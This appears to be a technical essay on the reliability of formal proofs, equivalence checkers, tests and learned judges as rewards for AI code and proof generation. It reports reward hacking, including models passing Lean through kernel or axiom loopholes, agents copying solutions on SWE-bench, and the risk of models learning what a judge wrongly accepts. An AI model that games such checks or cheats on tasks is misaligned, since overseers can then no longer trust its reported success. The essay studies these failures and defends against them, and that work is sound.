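Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 mathematics problems written in Lean. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, though this doesn't give an error rate because many of the problems are versions of one another. Some of the faulty problems have assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model can "solve" such a problem without doing the mathematics. Similarly, if no input meets a function's precondition, any code for that function passes the check. A solver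 can rule this out by finding one valid input. To detect a precondition that some inputs meet but that is still too narrow, a team can record real calls to the function and count how many meet it.

The reviewer should then see whether the check covers every result people rely on. Rose and Bansal assume that machine code always has enough stack space, so a version that needs far more stack space than the original could pass the check and then crash. The EquiVM theorem for smart contracts doesn't cover gas, events or the data that explains why a call failed.

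Running time can matter for security as well as speed. Suppose a reference program compares a guess with a secret of eight lower-case letters and always checks all eight, while the candidate stops at the first wrong letter. They return the same answer for every guess, so they are equivalent. But an attacker who can measure the candidate's running time can find the letters one by one, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. Without the timing, it could take up to 26^8 guesses, or about 209 billion. Preventing this requires a separate check that the running time doesn't depend on the secret. For memory use and logs, ordinary measurements and tests may be enough.

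### A model that differs from the real system

If code that was proved correct fails when it runs, the checker's model of the language or machine may be wrong. Alive2 missed some known LLVM bugs, five of them because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables.

Code outside the proof can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes fuzzing lean-zip, a ZIP library with machine-checked proofs, by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzing found two faults, both outside the proved code. The library's archive reader used a size written in the file without checking it, which let an attacker make the program fail, and no specification covered this. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A size calculation overflowed, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes for a read that could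 be enormously longer. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

A compiler can introduce errors after the proof is finished. Donaldson (2026) warns in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a bug in a verified language's code generator is especially hard to notice, because both the source code and its proof are correct. Fuzzing has found bugs in both the verifier and the compiler for Dafny.

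Whether a proof's assumptions hold can depend on the hardware. The GPU proofs by Browne and colleagues require both programs to use the same exponential function. They do if both run on one device with one library, but they may not if the reference program runs on a CPU and the candidate on a GPU.

The remedy is to test the model against the real system. The Ethereum model that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou use passes every official conformance test for the version of Ethereum it describes. Passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove the model correct, but fixing each error they find helps everyone who uses the model.

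### Bugs in solvers and proof kernels

An SMT solver can be wrong in two ways. It may report a false counterexample, which is easy to detect by running both programs on it. Or it may report that no counterexample exists when one does, which causes a false acceptance. Lopes and colleagues had found six bugs in the solver Z3. *Once4All* (2025) fuzzes the newest versions of Z3 and another solver, cvc5, to look for both kinds of error.

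Donaldson describes a tool called Equifuzz that tests commercial equivalence checkers for hardware. Chip designers trust these checkers enough to approve designs based on their results. Equifuzz generates complicated designs that, by construction, do the same thing as a trivial one. If the checker reports a difference, it has rejected a correct design. Its counterexample often shows the wrong value the checker calculated, so the researchers then have it try to prove that the design produces this value. If the proof succeeds, they have turned a false rejection into a false acceptance. They found several bugs of each kind in major commercial checkers, all of which have since been fixed.

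Fuzzing also led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs. Even so, Donaldson is not convinced that bugs in such tools pose much danger in practice. That doubt is reasonable for code that people write, which rarely resembles a fuzzer's output.

Proof kernels are much smaller than solvers, but they have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a missing check in how Lean's kernel handles a complicated kind of data type. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Their release note (Lean, 2026) states that the bug could also let a false proof past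 comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

The clearest sign of a bug in a proof checker is that two checkers give different results on the same proof. The fix is to update the faulty checker and recheck every proof it accepted.

### Unproved assumptions

A finished proof can contain a placeholder for a missing step, or an axiom that nobody intended to allow. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's normal checks. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows a similar case from a smaller version of the model. The proof compiled and looked like an ordinary induction, but Lean's list of the axioms it used included the placeholder.

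The remedy is to accept only proofs that rely on Lean's standard axioms, as Liao and colleagues do with Trivet. The reviewer should also confirm that the theorem still exists, because the bug could make Lean drop it without reporting an error.

Sometimes the extra axiom is deliberate. Lean's native_decide command runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou need it because calculations on a large contract's bytecode exhaust the kernel's stack. Their proofs may well be right, but they depend on more software than proofs checked by the kernel alone. Browne and colleagues similarly trust the SMT solver's verdict, although they note that researchers are working on turning such verdicts into proofs that Lean can check.

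### A one-in-10,000 error during training

If a checker makes an error once in every 10,000 checks, a compiler engineer who checks 1,000 changes a year would encounter one about once a decade. A model in training produces 10,000 programs within hours or days.

If one in every 10,000 programs a model writes is wrong but passes because of a checker bug, a million samples would contain about 100 false acceptances. With 512 samples per step, as in DeepSeek-R1's first training run, the first false acceptance would more likely than not appear within 14 steps.

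A hundred false rewards in a million would barely affect training if the rate stayed the same. But GRPO strongly reinforces a false acceptance that is the only success in its group, which makes similar programs more likely. Suppose this doubles the rate every 200 steps. With 500 samples per step, a million samples take 2,000 steps, enough for ten doublings:

0.01% × 2^10 ≈ 10%

By the end, about one program in ten would exploit the bug, and there would be about 15,000 false acceptances in total instead of 100. The doubling time is invented, and real growth could be faster, slower or absent. The model can learn to exploit the bug only if writing something in particular triggers it, which rules out random hardware faults, for example.

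Hard tasks are the most vulnerable. If a model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts and triggers the bug equally often, half of its rewards on that task are false from the start.

### What models have done so far

The DeepSeek proofs show that a model trained against Lean can produce invalid proofs that pass, but not that training made such proofs more common. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, GasStationManager (2025) examined one of these proofs and found that the faulty step was a failed attempt to prove something true, so the model may simply have made a mistake that happened to pass.

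*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) treats the problem as reward hacking. During training, the team screened the model's proofs for altered theorems and made-up axioms. The integrity audit for Dafny and Python programs checks for the same kinds of cheating.

These exploits used loopholes outside the kernel. People found the 2026 bugs inside the kernel because they were looking for them, often with help from AI. Kumar knew that his Collatz proof was false. Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Lean release note. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits, while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, found a fault outside the kernel that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. Models can evidently find such bugs when asked to, but there appears to be no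 published case of a model learning during training to exploit a proof kernel or an equivalence checker such as Alive2.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but three invalid proofs are too few to establish that. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether some of them came from reward hacking.

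The same post announces a $256 bet between its two writers, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. Both expect models to cheat. Max argues that the cheating will become too subtle for a quick review. Thomas expects exploits to be fragile, because Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

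### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Added cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| List each proof's axioms and compare its theorem with the original | Usually seconds per proof | Kernel bugs and weak theorems |
| Recheck proofs with an independent kernel | About one more proof check | Bugs that the model can trigger in both kernels |
| Run a second SMT solver on accepted candidates | One more solver run each, and more undecided results | Errors in the formula that both solvers receive |
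| Run held-out tests on proved code | Often seconds per candidate, plus the work of writing tests | Differences on untested inputs |
| Include tasks that are impossible to solve honestly | A small share of the training samples | Exploits that the model uses only on other tasks |
| Have people audit random acceptances | Minutes or hours of work each | Rare errors |
| Run the checker where the agent can't change it | Setup work, and time to transfer each proof | Bugs in the checker itself |

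Checking a proof with a second kernel helps most when the two kernels' errors are unrelated. If each wrongly accepted one proof in 10,000, both would then accept the same wrong proof only once in 100 million. Real kernels are less independent. Slides from Lean (2026) list nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn among the alternatives to the official C++ kernel, but lean4lean shared a bug with the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. A second kernel also can't recheck calculations that enter a proof as axioms through native_decide. For the nine large EquiVM proofs, which each took between 4 and 46 minutes to check, a second kernel of similar speed would roughly double the checking time.

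A second solver takes less compute if it runs only on candidates the first one accepts. If the first solver accepts one candidate in five, the second adds about 20% to the number of solver runs. A trainer also has to decide how to treat candidates on which the second solver times out. Rejecting them is safer for a final review, but in training it would penalize correct code that the second solver can't check within the time limit.

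Held-out tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can expose a wrong formal model, an overly narrow precondition or a faulty compiler. They have to stay out of the reward, because an AI trained on their results can learn to write wrong code that passes both the tests and the formal check.

Random audits can reliably detect an exploit that has spread, but they usually miss one that has just begun. If 10% of accepted candidates are wrong, a careful audit of 50 will find at least one wrong candidate 99.5% of the time. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the same audit will find one only 0.5% of the time. Auditing 50 candidates at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours.

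GasStationManager suggests adding false theorems to the training tasks, since any accepted proof of one reveals a fault in the checker. For equivalence checking, a trainer could ask for proofs that two programs are equivalent when they are known to differ. If trainers discard every model they catch this way, the remaining models may be the ones that avoid the traps. GasStationManager also had two language models read an invalid DeepSeek proof, and both found the unfinished step. Both also rejected a valid proof, so a learned judge is better suited to flagging proofs for closer inspection than to deciding whether they are valid.

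Isolation matters because Lean proofs can run programs while Lean processes them. The bug Hulin found can be exploited only if a malicious program runs in the same process as the kernel. It does not affect comparator, which exports the finished proof as plain data and checks it separately, so the agent's code never runs alongside the checker. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, this export does not protect against some other kernel bugs, and users need an external checker such as nanoda to catch them.

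Running every defence on every sample would slow training considerably. In the Lean discussion, Jason Rute proposed using a fast check for rewards, a stricter one periodically, and the strict check for every final result. If the strict check takes ten times as long as the fast one and runs on 2% of the samples, it adds 20% to the checking time. When it finds an exploit, the trainer has to fix the checker and probably return to a copy of the model saved before the exploit spread, discarding the training since then.

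## Repository changes: tests, learned judges and combined checks

Most AI-written changes go into repositories with many files, external libraries and connections to other systems. No equivalence checker covers all of that, so teams accept or reject these changes based mainly on tests and, increasingly, learned judges. How much a proof would add depends on how often those two signals are wrong.

On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most of this research uses, a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests written for the issue and breaks none that passed before. Agents can meet this standard without solving the issue themselves. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports that one of its agents retrieved material containing the solution in about 4% of attempts on training tasks. Of those attempts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. The team then removed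 badly specified tasks and monitored the agent for such shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues resolved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share resolved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A proof would not have detected the copying, because a copied fix is still correct.

Tests also need a working copy of each project with the right libraries installed. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dockerless* that many private and older projects lack this setup or have too few tests. This is the main reason for judging patches without running them.

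### Similarity to the known fix

The least compute-intensive way to do this is to compare a patch's text with a fix known to work. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward on past GitHub changes. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. A Python routine scored every other answer between 0 and 1 by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length of the two texts.

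Suppose the known fix contains the line `if i < n:`. The routine gives these scores to two alternatives:

| Candidate line | Equivalent to the fix | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if i <= n:` | No | 0.95 |
| `if n > i:` | Yes | 0.56 |

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions that look different, but training with it still improved the model a lot. Given the files that needed changing, the trained model fixed 34.8% of issues, compared with 29.6% for a model that learned from worked examples and 5.4% for the original model. The original model's score was low largely because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format. The full system resolved 41.0% of issues, but it wrote 500 patches for each one and used tests to choose among them.

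### Predicting test results by reading code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) measured how well text similarity separates correct patches from incorrect ones. On 200 patches by an AI agent, half of them correct, the best similarity cut-off gave 73% accuracy. They chose the cut-off using the same 200 patches, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86% in a single reply, without exploring the repository. It reached 93% when it could explore the repository and had to fill in a template, still without running the project's code.

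The template makes the model list what each patch changes, trace what each test would do with each patch, and cite the code behind every claim. In one task from the web framework Django, two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year, and both seem to return "76" for the year 476. Without the template, the model assumed that one patch called Python's built-in `format` function. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and would crash when given a number.

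In these experiments, Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if every test in the repository gives the same result for both. Two patches that pass every test therefore count as equivalent even if they differ on an input that no test covers. The 93% measures how well the model predicts test results, which is of little use to a team that can run the tests.

Ugare and Chandra also built a harder set of 170 pairs, including patches that look alike but get different test results. The template raised accuracy on this set from 78.2% to 88.8%. With it, the model recognized 93.0% of the equivalent pairs and 82.9% of the differing ones. These percentages imply 100 equivalent and 70 differing pairs, so the model wrongly accepted 12 of the 70. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptance could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. Across the two sets, the model's mistakes included not following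 the code far enough, guessing what a library function does from its name, and noticing a difference but wrongly dismissing it.

### Learned judges for choosing and training

A judge can also work without a known fix. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for each issue, and another model then marks each patch against the list. Every item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. If the weights are 3, 3, 2 and 1 and a patch fails only the second item, it scores 6/9, or about 0.67.

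One model in their experiment resolved 39.6% of issues with a randomly chosen patch. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 patches raised this to 54.2%, while a perfect choice would have given 65.6%. The checklist and the marking cost about $0.29 per issue.

These checklists can catch faults that the tests miss. GPT-5 reviewed the checklist items failed by patches that had passed the tests but scored poorly, and it judged 54% of the objections useful. Some of these patches had treated a symptom without fixing its cause. Many of the other objections were redundant or demanded one particular way of writing the fix.

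The stronger the models, the less there is to gain from choosing among their patches. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the judge chose among three patches from different models and reached a success rate of 78.2%. The patches' average success rate was 76.1%, and perfect choices would have reached 84.4%.

A judge that is good at choosing patches can still be a bad reward for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges that improved the choice of patches by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training went smoothly with the first judge but collapsed with the second. Training uses every patch's score, whereas choosing a patch depends only on which one scores highest.

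Shum and colleagues therefore recommend two more measures, AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct. The judge that worked as a reward had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other judge's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

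Their final judge had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on patches by two Qwen models, so it put more than one in five right-wrong pairs in the wrong order. They combined it with tests:

reward = judge's score + 1 if the issue's tests pass, + 0 if they fail, or − 0.5 if the agent did not finish

The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so it can't raise the reward of a patch that fails the tests above that of one that passes. After training with this reward, a model resolved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone.

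Zeng and colleagues went further and removed tests from the reward. Their Dockerless judge sends agents to search the repository for evidence, then compares the patch with the known fix. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified patches was 0.81, against 0.76 for GPT-5.4 with no special training. A model trained with the judge's rewards resolved 62.0% of issues, compared with 62.4% when trained with real tests. But both runs started from a model that already resolved 60.6%, so the small difference in final rates could hide a larger difference in reward quality.

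### Judging complete programs

In a repository, a judge has to find the relevant code before reasoning about it. EquiBench, Li and colleagues' collection of program pairs, avoids this step by supplying complete programs. In the first round of tests, in early 2025, the best of 17 models, o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of pairs. On programs for graphics processors, it recognized 90.5% of the differing pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It apparently treated programs that looked different as if they behaved differently. But it also called one pair equivalent after Li and colleagues had created a bug in one of the programs by removing a barrier that synchronized its threads.

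Today's models are much better on short programs. In *CodeWalk* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 98.8% of single pairs and Kimi K3 on 95.3%. When the benchmark chained ten pairs together, accuracy fell to 72.3% and 73.3%. Both models still recognized nearly all the differing chains, but only about half of the equivalent ones. A model that recognizes 97% of equivalent pairs would recognize about 74% of equivalent chains of ten if its errors were independent. Both models did worse than that, so their bias toward answering "different" increased as the code grew longer.

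This is the opposite of the pattern on the 170 hard patches, where the judge accepted too many differing pairs, which looked alike by design. A judge can therefore err in either direction, and a team should measure those errors on its own kind of code. Training on one kind of code may not carry over to another. The judge that Poon and Miceli Barone trained on Haskell programs improved little or not at all on EquiBench's C, assembly and graphics-processor pairs.

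### A judge that can abstain

FEAGENT, the assessment agent by Kachroo and colleagues, uses language models to look for differences but leaves the verdict to fixed rules. It has five steps:

1. Ordinary software turns each version into a graph of its functions, branches, data flow and outside effects. A call that it can't trace stays in the graph as an unknown.
2. FEAGENT matches corresponding parts of the two versions and lists questions about them, such as whether both reject a zero denominator with the same error.
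3. A language model answers the questions from small pieces of the graph and must cite the code for each claim.
4. Another model proposes inputs that might expose a difference. Two separate copies then each predict what one version does, without seeing the other version or its prediction.
5. A fixed program compares the predictions and applies the rules.

FEAGENT returns "inequivalent" if it finds a clear difference that doesn't depend on an unknown fact about the environment. It returns "equivalent" only if every required question has an answer, nothing contradicts the verdict, and confidence is above a set threshold. Otherwise, it returns "unclear". An "equivalent" verdict is not a proof, because it rests on a limited number of inputs and on predictions that may be wrong. A team can send the unclear cases to another check, which it couldn't do if the judge always had to answer yes or no.

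Kachroo and colleagues tested FEAGENT on 331 AI-written patches that had passed all their SWE-bench tests. It flagged 109 as different from the reference fix. They then ran each flagged patch and its reference fix on an input chosen to expose the difference. They confirmed 94 differences, could not reproduce 14, and reached no conclusion on one. So at least 28.4% of the patches that passed their tests behaved differently from the reference fix. The true share could be higher, because they did not run this check on the other 222.

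In one confirmed case from Django, the reference fix and the candidate both rename a database record and return nothing. The reference fix then clears the stored copies for every database, while the candidate clears them only for the default one, a difference that comparing return values would miss.

### Why a difference is not always a fault

A confirmed difference shows only that a patch is not equivalent to one particular fix. An issue may ask for an error message without giving its wording, so two correct patches can print different text. The candidate may also handle a case that the reference fix ignores, or the reference fix may have a bug. Kachroo and colleagues call extra behaviour an "extension" and leave the question of whether it is an improvement to human judgement or the issue's requirements. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generates tests that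 distinguish passing patches from the reference fix, and uses a similarly cautious term, "suspicious", for the patches it catches.

Penalizing every such difference would discourage correct alternatives, just as the text-similarity reward does.

A difference is more serious when a benchmark has labelled the two programs equivalent. FEAGENT's verdicts differed from EquiBench's labels on 230 of 1,200 Python pairs, and running the programs proved the label wrong in 216 of those cases. In one pair, both programs add up the first 16 digits after the decimal point of a fraction. For 10/3, the program that uses long division correctly returns 48, but the other returns 50 because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the last digit to 5.

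Li and colleagues labeled two programming contest submissions equivalent if the contest had accepted both, but the contest's tests had missed differences between some of them. Among pairs with different algorithms and the original variable names, 111 of the 200 "equivalent" labels were wrong. A perfect judge would have matched at most 289 of the 400 labels in that category, or 72%. The o3-mini model matched 84%, so if both studies used the same pairs, it must have agreed with at least 48 wrong labels.

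### Combining the checks

A team can apply the strongest check first and use weaker ones only for what remains undecided.

A proof comes first because it covers every allowed input. A counterexample rejects the patch if the behaviour was supposed to stay the same.

When the prover can't decide whether the old and new code are equivalent, a run-time check can protect users after release. The program keeps the old code, runs both versions on each real input, and returns the old result if they differ. A compiler that uses a language model to speed up loops can add this check to the loops that Alive2 leaves undecided. Running both versions can cancel the speedup, unless the comparison runs in parallel or covers many results at once. The method also requires the old result to be right and a second run to be harmless, so it doesn't suit a bug fix or a function that charges a card.

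Differential testing runs both versions before release, as DEEPDIFF does for security patches. It covers only the test inputs, whereas a run-time check covers every input that occurs in use.

A learned judge comes next, mainly for code that the team can't run. A person then reviews what is still undecided and any differences that may be intentional.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, of which 200 are wrong, and a judge performs as it did on the 170 hard pairs. It accepts 93% of the 800 right patches, which is 744, and 17.1% of the 200 wrong ones, which is about 34. About 4.4% of the accepted patches are then wrong:

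34.2 / (744 + 34.2) ≈ 4.4%

Now suppose that proofs settle 30% of both kinds first and make no mistakes. They accept 240 right patches and reject 60 wrong ones. The judge receives the other 560 right patches and 140 wrong ones, and accepts about 521 and 24. The share of wrong patches among all those accepted falls only to about 3.1%. Greater proof coverage would reduce it further:

| Patches settled by proof | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Share of accepted patches that are wrong | The same share if the judge accepts half of wrong patches |
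|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 | 56 | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 32 | 53 | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 24 | 39 | 3.1% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 14 | 22 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 3 | 6 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Equivalence checking alone can probably settle closer to 5% of agents' changes today than 30%. The old program is a full reference for only about a tenth of those changes, and Alive2 settled about 22% of the changed functions in ordinary C programs. Patches that change several functions are harder. If a checker has an independent 50% chance of settling each function, it will fully settle a patch that changes four functions about 6% of the time.

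The table also assumes that the patches settled by proof are no easier for the judge than the rest. The proofs would prevent no false acceptances if the judge would have rejected all 60 wrong patches that the prover refuted, and would prevent all 34 if those 60 included every wrong patch that the judge would have accepted. Short, self-contained functions are easy for both provers and judges, so the real benefit is probably smaller than the table shows.

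Adding differential testing catches more errors but requires more human review. Suppose it performs as DEEPDIFF did, flagging 64% of wrong patches and 18% of right ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the judge's. If it checks the 700 patches left after the proofs, and the judge then sees only those it doesn't flag, the number of wrong patches accepted falls from 24 to about 9, or 1.3% of accepted patches. The number a person has to review rises from about 155 to 264. At ten minutes each, 264 reviews take 44 hours.

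### Training against the judge

The 17.1% comes from patches by agents that had not trained against this judge. A model that does train against it may learn which wrong patches the judge accepts. For example, this judge sometimes guesses what library functions do, so a model could earn more reward by moving its changes into library calls that the judge can't read. Without proofs, if the judge came to accept half of all wrong patches, the share of accepted patches that are wrong would rise from 4.4% to 11.8% (last column of the table).

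Shum and colleagues found that with judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, choosing from more patches could make the results worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong patch whose mistakenly high score gets it chosen.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the checks have to improve with it. The Dockerless result shows that a learned reward can stay effective over one training run. A trainer can measure how much the judge is deteriorating by running tests, or proofs where possible, on a random sample of the patches it accepts.

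Proofs limit the damage because making a patch more persuasive doesn't make it easier to prove. If proofs settle 90% of patches, then even with a judge that accepts half of the wrong patches among the rest, only 1.2% of accepted patches would be wrong, provided the prover has no bug the model can exploit.

### Whether proofs can cover repositories

Ugare and Chandra consider full formalization impractical for ordinary repositories because it would require defining the exact meaning of every language and framework a project uses. They also wrote in March 2026 that language models still struggled with the syntax of proof assistants. They suggest combining a model's reasoning with symbolic execution or other lightweight formal methods.

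Their second objection is already weaker, because later in 2026 models wrote complete proofs for translated programs and for smart contracts with over a thousand lines of source code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* also supports the view that easier proofs will change what is practical. Its agent's patches and proofs improved together, although tests still had to check the patches.

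Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the first objection, because people would still have to check each definition against the real system. Proof coverage will therefore probably grow fastest for functions that only calculate something, and more slowly for code that depends on frameworks and outside services. In the estimate above, the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls below 2% only if proofs settle more than half of all patches.
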